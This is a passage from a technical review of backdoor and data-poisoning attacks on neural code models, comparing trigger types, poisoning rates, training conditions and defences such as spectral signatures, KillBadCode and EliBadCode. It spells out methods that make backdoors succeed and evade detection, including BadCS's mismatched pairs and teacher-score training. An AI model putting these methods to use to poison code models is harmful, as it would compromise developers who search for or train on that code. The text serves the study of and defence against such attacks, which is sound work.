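Dead code is still used alongside the newer triggers. *AKRASIA* (2026), which describes an attack on code models that reason before they answer, uses fixed, grammatical and adaptive triggers. It also adds a trigger that works only when a comment and dead code appear together. The table below gives success rates for static targets before any defence, with ranges covering the different models and tasks in each study.

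| Trigger | Study | Poisoning rate of the whole training set | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed dead code | Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi | 1–5% | 93.6–99.9% |
| Fixed dead code | Yang and colleagues | 5% | 100% |
| Fixed dead code | Ye and colleagues | 1% | 90.6–100% |
| Grammatical dead code | Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi | 1–5% | 94.6–99.9% |
| Grammatical dead code | Yang and colleagues | 5% | 100% |
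| Four families together | Li and colleagues | 2% | 98.3% on average |
| Fixed name token | Ye and colleagues | 1% | 70.7–99.7% |
| Equivalent rewrites | Ye and colleagues | 1% | 70.5–97.7% |
| Adaptive names, AFRAIDOOR | Yang and colleagues | 5% | 93.8–98.5% |
| Adaptive names, AFRAIDOOR | Ye and colleagues | 1% | 88.2–99.7% |
| Adaptive names, AFRAIDOOR, built on other data | *Transferable Backdoor Attacks* | 5% | 63.3–94.1% |
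| Adaptive names, STAB, built on other data | *Transferable Backdoor Attacks* | 5% | 76.5–96.8% |

Rows from the same study are comparable because they use the same models, data and poisoning rate. Ye and colleagues' rows are the most useful for comparing trigger families because they cover four triggers at a low poisoning rate. However, their results are noisy, so only large differences are meaningful.

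Two comparisons between studies are also reasonable. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi used nearly the same dead code on Python method names as Yang and colleagues, and their results at 5% agree closely. Two independent studies tested AFRAIDOOR on method names in CodeSearchNet, using the same two families of pretrained models. It reached 97–98% in the original study and 94–95% in the later one, so the later team's version seems fair.

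Li and colleagues' average isn't directly comparable with the other defect detection results because they left out some inputs. For the same task, Ye and colleagues list a 0% success rate for unpoisoned models with no trigger, but this doesn't measure how often the edit alone would change the label. Their 70.5% for rewrites may therefore overstate the backdoor's effect. This problem hardly affects the figures for repair and summarization.

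## Experiments on poisoning rate, sample choice and training

Even with a good trigger, an attack can fail because the attacker has too few poisoned examples, the examples teach the model little, or the developers train the model in a way that hinders the backdoor. Comparisons of triggers usually hold these conditions fixed, so they don't measure how much the trigger matters relative to them. Its relative importance differs between tasks. In code search, attackers who controlled the training succeeded with every trigger they tried. In defect detection, with only about 20 poisoned examples, the trigger mattered more than the choice of examples.

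### Plain poisoning and BadCS

*BadCS* compares two attacks on code search. In plain poisoning, the researchers picked training pairs at random, then added the target word to each pair's description and the trigger to its function. In the full BadCS attack, they also changed how they paired the examples and how they trained the model. They attacked a BiRNN, a small Transformer, CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, which is related to CodeBERT but also uses the flow of data through a program.

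The experiments used fixed dead code, grammatical dead code, and a name trigger that gives every poisoned function the same new name. The table shows the ANR in Python after plain poisoning of 10% of the training set.

| Trigger | BiRNN | Transformer | CodeBERT | GraphCodeBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed dead code | 41.28% | 33.65% | 7.63% | 4.78% |
| Grammatical dead code | 54.42% | 36.48% | 15.01% | 7.09% |
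| Name trigger | 11.66% | 17.34% | 4.82% | 5.24% |

The choice of trigger made a large difference on the BiRNN, where the name trigger did about 30 points better than fixed dead code, while grammatical dead code had no visible effect. On GraphCodeBERT, all three results were within 2.4 points of each other. The name trigger was the best on three of the four models in both Java and Python. However, few functions ranked near the top with any trigger. The highest ASR@5 in Python was 9.22%, for fixed dead code on GraphCodeBERT.

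Sun and colleagues' BADCODE used name tokens already associated with the target word, which left open whether a name trigger needs that association to work well. The new function name in *BadCS* had no such association and still beat dead code on most models. But it replaced the whole original name, and losing that clue could make a model rely more on the trigger. A token added to the name, as in BADCODE, might not have the same advantage.

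With the full BadCS attack, the differences between triggers almost disappeared. In Python, ASR@5 ranged from 91.46% to 100%, and the three triggers were within 0.8 points of each other on any one model. In Java, it ranged from 80.93% to 100%, and the triggers differed by at most 2.2 points.

### How re-pairing and retraining help the trigger

The first of BadCS's two components, poisoned sample generation, changes only the data. BadCS draws 30% of the training pairs at random, sorts their descriptions into three groups by the words they contain, and keeps a third of each group to make the sample varied. It then matches each description with the function in the sample that fits it least, and adds the target word and the trigger to these mismatched pairs.

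A mismatch between a description and its function helps because it leaves more loss for the model to reduce by learning the trigger. Suppose the model has to pick the right function for a description out of 32. If the description fits its function well, the model may already give that function a probability of 0.99. The loss is then −log 0.99, or 0.01, and learning the trigger could hardly reduce it further. If the description has nothing to do with the function, almost nothing but the trigger can help the model choose. Without the trigger, it can only guess, and the loss is −log(1/32), or about 3.5. About three of the 32 functions will carry the trigger, so a model that connects it with the target word has to guess among only those three, which cuts the loss to about 1.1.

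With fixed dead code, this component alone raised the ASR@5 in Python from 0.04% to 92.90% on the BiRNN and from 0.02% to 99.96% on the Transformer. The results in Java were similar. The researchers did not change the dead code, so these results are strong evidence that it did not cause the earlier failure. They tested only fixed dead code in this way, so another trigger might do slightly better. They also did not test the grouping and the re-pairing separately, though the re-pairing probably accounts for most of the increase.

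An attacker doesn't need to control training for this component, but does need about 25,000 functions paired with descriptions that don't fit them. These mismatched pairs also made ordinary search slightly worse. The BiRNN's MRR in Python was 0.581, compared with 0.590 for the clean model.

The second component makes BadCS a training-controlled attack. The researchers first train a clean model, the teacher, and then train the backdoored model to reproduce the teacher's similarity scores. They change only the scores for queries that contain the target word. If y(c) is the teacher's score for function c, the backdoored model has to learn

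s(c) = 1.5 × max y, if c carries the trigger

s(c) = y(c), otherwise

where max y is the teacher's highest score for any function in the list. If the teacher gives three functions scores of 8, 5 and 2, and the third carries the trigger, its new score is 12 and it moves to first place. The training therefore sets the ranking directly, and any pattern that the code encoder can recognize will serve as a trigger.

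This component raised ASR@5 to between 99.98% and 100% on the two small networks without any re-pairing. It also preserved ordinary search, because the model copies the teacher on clean queries. In most tests, the model trained with the full attack had a slightly higher MRR than the clean model.

Attackers who controlled training also needed less data. On the BiRNN with 1% of the training set poisoned, the second component alone reached an ASR@5 of 97.39% in Python and 85.87% in Java. Adding the mismatched pairs raised these figures to 99.52% and 98.08%.

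### Why the order of the models reversed

Plain poisoning in *BadCS* worked better on the pretrained models than on the small networks. *You See What I Want You to See* had found the opposite, with CodeBERT the most robust of the three models tested. Several conditions differed between the studies, but both used a few lines of logging code as the fixed trigger, so the trigger is unlikely to explain the disagreement.

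| Condition or result | Wan and colleagues | *BadCS*, plain poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| ANR on the BiRNN | 4.43% | 41.28% |
| ANR on CodeBERT | 29.07% | 7.63% |
| Target word | "file", in about 6% of descriptions | a string in about 0.1% of descriptions |
| Poisoned functions | about 25,000 (6.2% of the set) | about 25,000 (10% of the set) |
| Starting place | middle of the list | place 500 |
| Passes over the data, BiRNN | 40 | 10 |
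| Passes over the data, CodeBERT | 4 | 10 |
| MRR of the clean BiRNN | 0.19 | 0.59 |

Each study applied the same candidate-list rule to all its models, so list length can't explain the reversal in which model was more robust.

The higher poisoning rate in *BadCS* is not a good explanation either. It might have helped the attack on CodeBERT, but it should have helped the attack on the BiRNN too.

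The target words differ more. Functions described with "file" resemble one another even without a trigger, because they open, read or write files, and a small network can learn the trigger as one more sign of that topic. *BadCS* added a rare string to descriptions of every kind, so the poisoned functions had only the trigger in common. It must have added the string to the test queries too, because measuring an ASR@5 of 0.02% requires thousands of queries, and a word that rare would occur naturally in only about 15 queries.

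The full attack succeeded on the BiRNN with the same word, so the model could recognize the rare string. It is unknown whether "file" would have made plain poisoning easier, because the comparison of ten target words, with frequencies from 0.1% to 9.9%, used only the full attack. That attack succeeded at least 98% of the time with every word.

Training time could explain both halves of the reversal. *BadCS* trained the BiRNN for a quarter as many passes as Wan and colleagues did, and CodeBERT for two and a half times as many. Each poisoned example therefore had less influence on the BiRNN and more on CodeBERT. But training time may not be the whole explanation, since CodeT5 had learned similar dead code in a single pass.

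The quality of the clean BiRNN may also have contributed. A network with an MRR of 0.19 fails to match most descriptions with their functions, so any extra clue, including a trigger, can help it more than it would help the better network in *BadCS*. By the same reasoning, CodeBERT should have been the hardest model to attack in *BadCS*, but it was not. An experiment that gave every model the same target word and number of passes would show which of these factors matters most.

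### Choosing examples when only a few are possible

Lee and colleagues asked whether an attacker who can poison only a few examples should choose them carefully. They set a trigger and then scored each candidate by how much the trigger itself pushes a model towards the target output. Let x be a program, T(x) the same program with the trigger, and N(T(x)) a version in which neutral filler replaces the trigger. If p is the probability that a scoring model gives to the target label y*, then

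score(x) = | log p(y* | T(x)) − log p(y* | N(T(x))) |

If the probability is 0.8 with the trigger and 0.4 with the filler, the score is log 2, or 0.69. For another program, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.85, so the score is 0.06. The second program already looks like an example of the target label, so the model would learn little about the trigger from it. The mismatched pairs in BadCS are based on similar reasoning, since both methods favour examples in which only the trigger accounts for the output.

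The attacker starts with a random set of candidates, trains the scoring model on them for one pass, replaces the lowest-scoring ones with new candidates, and repeats this ten times. For defect detection, the whole search took about 56 minutes. The table shows the results for CodeBERT on that task with 0.1% of the training set (21 functions) poisoned.

| Trigger | ASR, unpoisoned model | ASR, random examples | ASR, chosen examples | Gain over unpoisoned, random | Gain over unpoisoned, chosen |
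|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed dead code, false condition | 56.7% | 60.6% | 70.7% | 3.9 | 14.0 |
| Grammatical dead code | 55.8% | 58.3% | 73.9% | 2.4 | 18.1 |
| Fixed dead code, true assertion | 50.8% | 57.4% | 61.1% | 6.6 | 10.3 |
| New function name | 63.4% | 89.2% | 92.8% | 25.8 | 29.4 |
| Number rewritten as an expression | 58.1% | 53.8% | 61.3% | −4.3 | 3.2 |

For this task and this amount of data, the choice of trigger mattered more than the choice of examples. Choosing the examples well instead of at random added between 4 and 16 points. With well-chosen examples, the gain over the unpoisoned model ranged from 3.2 to 29.4 points depending on the trigger. The new function name did better with random examples than any other trigger did with chosen ones.

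The advantage of careful choice is less certain than it looks in the table. The figures for chosen examples are averages of three runs, with standard deviations of 2 to 6 points, and those for random examples come from five runs that varied more. At a poisoning rate of 0.3%, the success rate for the assertion was 12 points higher with random examples than with chosen ones. But bad examples can clearly weaken an attack. When the researchers kept the lowest-scoring candidates instead of the highest, the success rate for the rewritten number at a poisoning rate of 0.5% was 60.6%, compared with 84.5% for random examples.

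In code repair, the triggers ranked differently and the choice of examples mattered more. At a poisoning rate of 0.20%, or 93 examples, the new function name succeeded in 50.7% of cases and the assertion in 73.4% when the examples were random. With chosen examples, the new name succeeded in 87.7% of cases and the assertion in 78.1%.

Success also depended on the victim model. In defect detection, with a poisoning rate of 0.3% and randomly chosen examples, the rewritten number succeeded in 60.4% of cases on CodeBERT and 89.0% on CodeT5. Testing only CodeBERT might have made this trigger look too weak. Lee and colleagues tested no larger models and say the advantage they report still needs to be verified on them.

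In clone detection, a single run is unreliable when few examples are poisoned. With an assertion as the trigger and a poisoning rate of 0.20%, poisoning randomly chosen examples gave an average success rate of 61.5%, with a standard deviation of 49.8 points. Five runs would produce about these figures if three succeeded completely and two failed. At such low rates, the average describes any one attack poorly, and comparing two triggers with one run each could easily rank the weaker one higher.

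The experiments also gave the attacker more power than someone who only contributes code. The attacker relabelled the chosen vulnerable functions as safe, but a contributor could not have changed Devign's manual labels. The attacker could also train the scoring model on all or part of the victim's training set. Using the full set did not help in defect detection, where examples chosen with a quarter of the data worked at least as well.

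### Number or share of poisoned examples

The poisoning rate is the number of poisoned examples divided by the size of the training set. An attacker has some influence over the number of poisoned examples but usually none over the size of the training set. Wang, Yang and colleagues varied the two separately in *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?* (ASE 2025), which studies models that describe Java functions in a sentence. They counted an attack as successful only if the model produced one exact target sentence, so chance successes hardly affect the results.

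The researchers fine-tuned CodeT5, its successor CodeT5+, and PLBART on functions from CodeSearchNet. In most tests, the training set had 10,000 functions. They used three triggers: fixed dead code, grammatical dead code, and an adaptive trigger. For the adaptive trigger, CodeT5+ wrote a line to suit each function, and the researchers placed that line inside a comment.

No attack worked with one poisoned example in 10,000. In eight of the nine combinations of model and trigger, the success rate rose from zero to above 80% somewhere between three and nine examples per 10,000. Above 50 examples, every combination exceeded 95%. Earlier studies mostly poisoned at least 1% of the data, a rate at which all these triggers succeed nearly every time. This may be why Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi found so little difference between fixed and grammatical dead code.

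At poisoning rates below 0.1%, fixed dead code generally did better than grammatical dead code, which did better than the adaptive trigger. In one exception, with eight poisoned examples on CodeT5, the adaptive trigger reached 71.1%, compared with 51.4% for fixed dead code and 42.4% for grammatical dead code.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples or on their share of the training set by keeping the number at 20 and enlarging the set. They chose 20 because half the projects in the Java part of CodeSearchNet supply at least that many functions. The table shows the success rates for the two largest sets.

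| Trigger | CodeT5, 300,000 functions | CodeT5, 454,451 functions | CodeT5+, 300,000 functions | CodeT5+, 454,451 functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed dead code | 82.9% | 2.2% | 61.1% | 2.9% |
| Grammatical dead code | 51.8% | 14.1% | 10.3% | 0.2% |
| Adaptive trigger | under 2% | 0% | about 49% | 0.02% |

Results from training sets of up to 300,000 functions show that the poisoning rate alone is a poor predictor of attack success. With fixed dead code as the trigger on CodeT5, 8 poisoned examples in 10,000 gave a success rate of 51.4%, and 20 in 300,000 gave 82.9%. The larger set would have needed 240 poisoned examples to have the same poisoning rate as the smaller one. At a rate of 0.01%, the one poisoned example in the set of 10,000 produced no backdoor, but the 20 in a set of 200,000 produced a working one.

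The number of poisoned examples alone doesn't reliably predict success either. When the training set grew by another half, the same 20 examples had almost no effect. The pattern is even clearer on PLBART, where eight examples in 10,000 gave a success rate of 89.1% with fixed dead code, while 20 in 100,000 gave zero. These results suggest that an attacker needs more poisoned examples as the training set grows, though on CodeT5 the number needed grew much more slowly than the set.

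With 20 poisoned examples among 454,451, the best success rate was 14.1%, and the other five were below 3%. The abstract calls this a successful attack, which is true in the sense that a clean model would almost never write the target sentence, so even 2% indicates a backdoor. The success rate of over 80% that the paper also highlights comes from one model and one trigger on the set of 300,000. The success rate of grammatical dead code on CodeT5 fell to 10% at 250,000 functions but was 51.8% at 300,000, so random variation probably explains part of the pattern.

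### Batch size and number of passes

Models learn from batches of examples, and each update follows the average of the gradients in a batch. If a batch has B examples and ℓᵢ is the loss on example i, the update to the parameters θ is in the simplest case

Δθ = −(η/B) Σᵢ ∇ℓᵢ

where η is the learning rate. With B = 1, a poisoned example determines a whole update. With B = 32, it contributes one thirty-second of an update and shares the rest with clean examples. Wang and colleagues expected small batches to strengthen backdoors for this reason, and their results agree. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, the average success rate over all models and triggers fell from above 80% at a batch size of 1 to below 5% at 32.

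The models trained with large batches may differ mainly in having learned less, so this result does not show that large batches protect a model. Ten passes over 10,000 functions make 100,000 updates at a batch size of 1 but only about 3,100 at a batch size of 32, while the formula shows that poisoned examples supply the same share of the total gradient in both cases. The quality of ordinary summaries supports this explanation for PLBART. After training on clean data, it scored 18.3 on BLEU-4, a measure of overlap with human-written text, at a batch size of 1 but only 2.7 at a batch size of 32, so it had barely learned the task. CodeT5 and CodeT5+ scored about 19 at a batch size of 1 and still above 17 at a batch size of 32, so poor training explains less of the effect on those two models.

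Other studies also planted backdoors with larger batches. *BadCS* used a batch size of 32, as did Lee and colleagues in defect detection, where 65 randomly chosen examples with fixed dead code gave a success rate of 89.6%. Wang and colleagues got most of their striking results with a batch size of one, which they chose because it made the attack most effective. Those results may not hold for developers who train with larger batches.

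The number of training passes had a more complicated effect. With five poisoned examples in 10,000, CodeT5 and PLBART showed almost no backdoor during the first three passes and a much stronger one afterwards. On CodeT5+, fixed dead code succeeded in over 90% of cases after four passes but only about 25% after ten. Wang and colleagues think the model had begun to memorize the five functions as wholes and no longer responded to the trigger in unfamiliar code. Aghakhani and colleagues had found that TrojanPuzzle also weakened with further fine-tuning in code completion. A study that measures success after a fixed number of passes may therefore measure one trigger at its peak and another before or after it.

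The model's *temperature*, which controls how often it picks less likely next tokens, mattered only for weak backdoors. With five poisoned examples, raising the temperature from 0 (always picking the most probable token) to 1.2 nearly halved the success rate of both kinds of dead-code trigger on CodeT5. With 50 or more, the same increase changed the success rate by less than one percentage point.

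### Length and rarity of the trigger

Wang and colleagues also varied the fixed dead code by adding one to ten words to the message inside it. On CodeT5+, with five poisoned examples, versions with one to five extra words had an average success rate of 2.4%, and those with six to ten had 29.6%.

Sun and colleagues expected the opposite for code search, arguing that a model would learn a single name more easily than several lines of code. Both claims may be right, since a summarizer has to learn one fixed sentence while a search model has to move a function towards a word. The evidence that longer triggers work better is also limited, because the summarization experiments always added the same ten words in the same order. Every longer trigger therefore contained all the shorter ones, and one very effective word in sixth place could produce the same result.

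Attacks with rarer trigger words were slightly more successful. The researchers made 96 versions of the dead code, each with a different word that occurs in 0.1–1% of the training functions, and correlated the word's frequency with the attack's success. The correlations were −0.22 for CodeT5, −0.11 for CodeT5+ and −0.40 for PLBART, so frequency accounts for at most about 16% of the variation within this narrow range. Symbols that never occurred in the training set worked better, with 17 of 18 tests exceeding the average success rate. In Sun and colleagues' search experiments, by contrast, rare strings had produced only a weak backdoor.

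## Tests of whether people and software notice the trigger

Most of the success rates so far come from undefended models. In practice, a developer may read a function before using it, and a team may screen its data before training on it. People and software tend to catch different triggers. In the best-known human study, students found nearly all the inserted dead code but fewer than half of the changed names. On pretrained models, one software method found most of the changed names but none of the dead code.

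### What six students noticed

To compare dead code with their own name triggers, Sun and colleagues recruited six computer science undergraduates who had no earlier knowledge of backdoors. Three first saw examples of attacks on image models, and the other three saw examples from natural language. For each kind of trigger, the researchers put the trigger into 25 of 100 clean functions and asked the students to label each function as clean or poisoned. The majority vote in each group of three decided the label.

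The researchers scored the groups by precision, recall and F1. Precision is the share of flagged functions that really were poisoned, and recall is the share of poisoned functions that the group flagged. F1 combines the two and is high only when both are high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The counts in the table follow from the published precision and recall.

| Trigger | Examples the group had seen | Poisoned functions found (of 25) | Clean functions flagged (of 75) | F1 |
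|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dead code | images | 23 | 5 | 0.87 |
| Grammatical dead code | natural language | 25 | 1 | 0.98 |
| One name token | images | 8 | 11 | 0.36 |
| One name token | natural language | 10 | 8 | 0.46 |
| Mix of five name tokens | images | 8 | 13 | 0.35 |
| Mix of five name tokens | natural language | 10 | 11 | 0.43 |

Sun and colleagues conclude that people can hardly recognize the name triggers. The F1 scores do look poor, since calling all 100 functions poisoned would score 0.40. But ten of the 18 functions the second group flagged were poisoned, while 18 picked at random would include only four or five. The students evidently noticed some of the changed names, but too few to be useful.

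Even with six participants, the gap between dead code and names is too wide to be an accident. The study is weaker evidence about dead code in general, because the students saw only the grammatical trigger, whose insertions are all very similar. Anyone who finds nearly the same pointless logging code in a quarter of 100 functions will probably become suspicious. The students also knew they were looking for something. Agreement within the groups was low for name triggers (a Fleiss kappa of about 0.2, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means full agreement), so another six students might have voted quite differently.

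These findings matter more for search results than for training data. Nobody reads 400,000 training functions, and people would be poor at detecting triggers in names even if they did. If 5% of the functions were poisoned with the mix of tokens and reviewers performed like the first group, fewer than one in ten of the functions they flagged would be poisoned. But a developer about to copy a function from a search engine does read it, and is likely to notice several pointless lines in a short function.

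Equivalent rewrites are also hard for people to spot. Ye and colleagues report that human experts identified them much less easily than inserted triggers.

### Looking for outliers among the vectors

Software has the advantage of being able to compare every training example with all the others. Two methods from image classification do this using a model's internal vectors. The developer trains a model on the suspect data, uses its vectors to decide which examples to discard, and trains a new model on the rest.

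*Spectral signatures* rely on the idea that a trigger shifts the vectors of all poisoned examples in the same direction. Let hᵢ be the model's vector for example i and h̄ the average of all the vectors. The method finds the direction v along which the vectors vary most and gives each example the score

sᵢ = ((hᵢ − h̄)·v)²

The developer then removes the examples with the highest scores. If the trigger causes the largest variation in the data, most of the removed examples will be poisoned. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi adapted the method to code by using several directions instead of one.

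*Activation clustering* uses k-means to split the vectors into two groups. The algorithm assigns each vector to the nearer of two centres, moves each centre to the middle of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing. The developer treats one group as clean and the other as poisoned.

Recall alone is a poor measure of detection methods, because a detector that flags everything has a recall of 100%. It needs to be read alongside the false-positive rate, the share of clean examples that the detector flags. A detector that flags examples at random has a recall equal to its false-positive rate.

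Sun and colleagues ran the two methods on CodeBERT and CodeT5 with the target words "file" and "data". The figures below are averages over those four combinations.

| Trigger | Clustering, recall | Clustering, false positives | Spectral, recall | Spectral, false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed dead code | 16.9% | 19.4% | 7.4% | 7.6% |
| Grammatical dead code | 15.3% | 20.3% | 7.6% | 7.7% |
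| One name token | 11.9% | 19.1% | 5.9% | 7.5% |
| Mix of five name tokens | 11.5% | 15.7% | 7.0% | 8.0% |

Neither spectral signatures nor activation clustering worked. Spectral signatures never found more than 8.5% of the poisoned functions and flagged clean functions at about the same rate. In all 16 tests, activation clustering flagged a smaller share of the poisoned functions than of the clean ones, so discarding the flagged functions would have slightly increased the share of poisoned ones in the remaining data. The lower recall for name triggers is not good evidence that they are harder to detect, because neither method worked on dead code either.

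In *BadCS*, spectral signatures flagged poisoned functions only slightly more often than clean ones on average. The method flagged 12–14% of the clean functions, and over all 24 combinations of language, trigger and model, its average recall was 15.3% against an average false-positive rate of 13.4%. No trigger was consistently easier to find. On GraphCodeBERT, the method found 28.85% of the functions with fixed dead code in Python, its highest recall, but only 7.33% in Java.

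Spectral signatures probably failed because functions differ in so many other ways. The direction of greatest variation in a code search model may separate database code from text processing, so the small shift from a trigger barely affects the outlier score. The amount of poisoned data also matters. *Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025) reports that spectral signatures were ineffective at extremely low poisoning rates, where the poisoned examples add little to the overall variation.

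### Masking one part of the code at a time

Another approach, *keyword identification*, looks for the trigger inside each example by hiding one token at a time and measuring how far the function's vector moves. In a backdoored model, hiding the trigger should move the vector much farther than hiding an ordinary token.

*BadCS* contains the clearest comparison of triggers for this method. The table shows recall.

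| Trigger and language | BiRNN | Transformer | CodeBERT | GraphCodeBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed dead code, Python | 29% | 93% | 0% | 0% |
| Grammatical dead code, Python | 43% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Name trigger, Python | 86% | 100% | 86% | 71% |
| Fixed dead code, Java | 60% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Grammatical dead code, Java | 60% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Name trigger, Java | 90% | 100% | 90% | 80% |

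For name triggers, the false-positive rate was below 3% in every test, but the test sets were tiny. The percentages fit 14 poisoned functions among 163 in Python and 10 among 119 in Java, so the difference between 86% and 71% is only two functions. They also imply that the method flagged exactly as many functions as were poisoned, a number that a real developer wouldn't know. Despite the small test sets, the method clearly failed to detect dead code in pretrained models, with zero detections in all eight tests.

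The contrast makes sense because hiding a name removes most or all of a trigger that consists of that name, while hiding one token in a trigger several lines long leaves the rest, which a pretrained model can probably still recognize. The small Transformer may have relied on a single distinctive token in the dead code, which would explain why masking worked there.

An experiment by Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning*, supports this explanation. They examined CodeDetector, Li and colleagues' defence for finding single tokens that greatly harm a model's performance. They trained a clone detection model on data poisoned with grammatical dead code, then inserted the tokens of one such trigger into clean examples one by one. The most harmful token lowered the model's F1 score by 0.01, far below CodeDetector's threshold of 0.3, but the complete trigger made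 the score collapse. The model had learned the combination of tokens, so searching for a single harmful token could not reveal the trigger.

CodePurify avoids this problem by masking whole statements. It measures how much each statement affects the model's confidence and then checks whether the effect is concentrated in one place. If qᵢ is statement i's share of the total change, the entropy

H = −Σᵢ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ

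is low when one statement accounts for nearly everything. Suppose a function has four statements. If each causes a quarter of the change, H is 2 bits. If one causes 90% and the others 3–4% each, H is about 0.6 bits, and that statement is probably the trigger. This should suit dead code better than masking single tokens, at least when the dead code fits into one statement.

### Checking how natural the code reads

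The methods above need a model that has already learned the backdoor. A naturalness check can screen the data before a model is trained on it, because it tests only whether the code looks like something a programmer would write. Programmers repeat themselves often, so even a simple statistical model can predict much of ordinary code. Code inserted without regard to its surroundings tends to be harder to predict.

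*Perplexity* measures how hard code is for a language model to predict. If the model gives a code function of n tokens the total probability p, the function's perplexity is p^(−1/n). If the model gave every token a probability of one in four, the perplexity would be 4. Lower values mean more predictable code.

ONION, a defence from natural language processing, deletes each token in turn and compares the perplexity before and after. Its score for token i is

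δᵢ = PPL(whole function) − PPL(function without token i)

A positive score means that the text reads more naturally without the token, so ONION treats the token as part of a trigger. On code, ONION can flag ordinary tokens and miss the trigger. In an example from Sun and colleagues, several ordinary tokens in a function scored positive, while every token of the inserted dead code scored negative. Deleting one token from a complete statement breaks the statement, which probably makes it look even less natural than the intact dead code.

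The same team built KillBadCode around a modified version of this test. It trains a small n-gram model on a few clean functions to predict each token from the few before it. It then adds up each token's effect on naturalness over the whole training set instead of judging functions separately. An ordinary token may make one function less natural and another more so, and these effects partly cancel, while a trigger token's effect accumulates over the many poisoned functions that contain it. KillBadCode then removes every function that contains a suspicious token.

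This design helps with dead code because the method can remove a function based on one recurring token, without identifying the whole trigger. The design may also explain many of the false alarms, since a trigger token, such as the name of a standard function, can also appear in plenty of clean code.

Programmers sometimes write dead code themselves, so Sun and colleagues tested whether this would confuse the method. They compared 20 clean functions containing such code with 20 poisoned ones. The programmers' dead code changed the perplexity score by −0.267 and the attacker's by +0.150, apparently because the programmers' lines suited their context. The difference is in the expected direction, but this is only a rough check because the sample is small. Inserted dead code also disturbed naturalness more than a single name token did, because it added more tokens.

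In the main tests, the researchers applied five poisoning strategies from three earlier attacks, including BADCODE, to defect detection, clone detection, code repair and code search. Over these 20 combinations, KillBadCode averaged 100% recall and an 8.30% false-positive rate. The fastest run took five minutes. On code search, KillBadCode did much better than methods that had performed no better than chance.

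Even with a false-positive rate of 8.30%, most of the code KillBadCode discards is clean. In a set of 100,000 functions with 2,000 poisoned ones, it would remove all 2,000 and about 8,100 clean ones. A developer with a large corpus can probably tolerate that loss, but the flagged functions would be a poor starting point for an investigation because four out of five would be clean.

In 2026, a team that apparently had no part in building KillBadCode repeated the test. *Transferable Backdoor Attacks for Code Models via Sharpness-Aware Adversarial Perturbation* reports results for three defences on CodeT5 with 5% of the training set poisoned. The table shows average recall over the three Python datasets.

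| Defence | Method naming, fixed dead code | Method naming, grammatical dead code | Summarization, fixed dead code | Summarization, grammatical dead code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 35.7% | 31.7% | 18.6% | 15.0% |
| ONION | 42.2% | 37.4% | 22.5% | 18.7% |
| KillBadCode | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

KillBadCode found nearly every function with dead code, and after the researchers filtered the data with it, both kinds of dead-code trigger had a success rate of zero. However, it removed clean functions at a higher rate than in the original study. The published F1 scores of 35–45% imply that only 21–29% of the functions it removed were poisoned. At a poisoning rate of 5%, that means a false-positive rate of roughly 13–20%.

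Spectral signatures did better in this method-naming test than in code search. When the trigger was fixed dead code, about 15% of the functions they flagged were poisoned, three times the share in the training set, but they still missed two thirds of the poisoned functions. The target was one fixed name, which may have made the poisoned functions cluster more closely than they would in a search model.

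All three defences caught adaptive triggers less often than dead code. *Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in code search. KillBadCode had 100% recall against effective earlier attacks, but every defence tested was much weaker against a newer one. Perfect scores against known triggers therefore can't be assumed to hold for new attacks.

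A check for unnatural code cannot detect context triggers in code completion, because the triggers themselves are ordinary code. It could only flag the payload or other oddities in the poisoned files.

### Reconstructing the trigger and unlearning it

Filtering the training data doesn't help someone who downloads a finished model. For that case, *Eliminating Backdoors in Neural Code Models via Trigger Inversion* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces EliBadCode, which searches the model itself for the trigger. The user needs full access to the model and some clean examples, but no poisoned ones.

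The search looks for tokens t that push clean functions x towards some output y when they are added to a name. In symbols, it tries to find

t̂ = argmin over t of the average of L( f(x ⊕ t), y )

where f is the model, L its loss and ⊕ the insertion. The user doesn't know which output the attacker chose, so the search runs once for each possible label. A backdoored model is much easier to push towards the attacker's label than towards any other, and an unusually low loss therefore gives the target away.

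One problem in searching for a trigger is the number of possible combinations. CodeBERT has a vocabulary of 50,265 tokens, and the researchers searched for a trigger of five tokens. They kept only tokens that could legally form part of a name, which left 15,838 for Java. When they skipped this step, the search failed and the attack still succeeded every time after the treatment.

The second problem is that the search may mistake an adversarial perturbation for the trigger. A perturbation is a string that happens to fool the model in certain positions, and almost any model has such weaknesses even if nobody planted them. To reduce this risk, EliBadCode masks each name in a function, finds the one that affects the model's loss least, and tries candidate triggers there. A real trigger should still work in that position because it works almost anywhere, but a perturbation usually needs a more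 sensitive one. With this step the search took 25 rounds instead of 52.

The search starts from five random tokens. In each round, the program uses the model's gradients to find replacements that should lower the loss, tries 64 variants, and keeps the best. It then drops tokens that contribute little, because unlearning harmless tokens could damage the model. Finally, it fine-tunes the model's last layer on clean examples, a fifth of which contain the reconstructed trigger with the correct label, so that the model learns to ignore the trigger.

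The researchers tested two name triggers on CodeBERT, CodeT5 and UniXcoder. One added a BADCODE token to a name, and the other replaced the function's whole name, as in Li and colleagues' attack. The table shows averages over the three models.

| Task and measure | Added token, before | Added token, after | Replaced name, before | Replaced name, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection, ASR | 99.76% | 2.64% | 99.04% | 0.93% |
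| Clone detection, ASR | 100% | 6.11% | 100% | 4.73% |
| Code search, ANR | 9.99% | 25.18% | 9.55% | 24.95% |

DBS, a similar defence from natural language processing, reduced the attack's success rate in defect detection only to 46.38% when the trigger was an added token, and had almost no effect when the trigger was a replaced name. EliBadCode also remained effective when the real trigger was ten tokens long, twice the length it searched for, with an attack success rate of 9.16% in clone detection.

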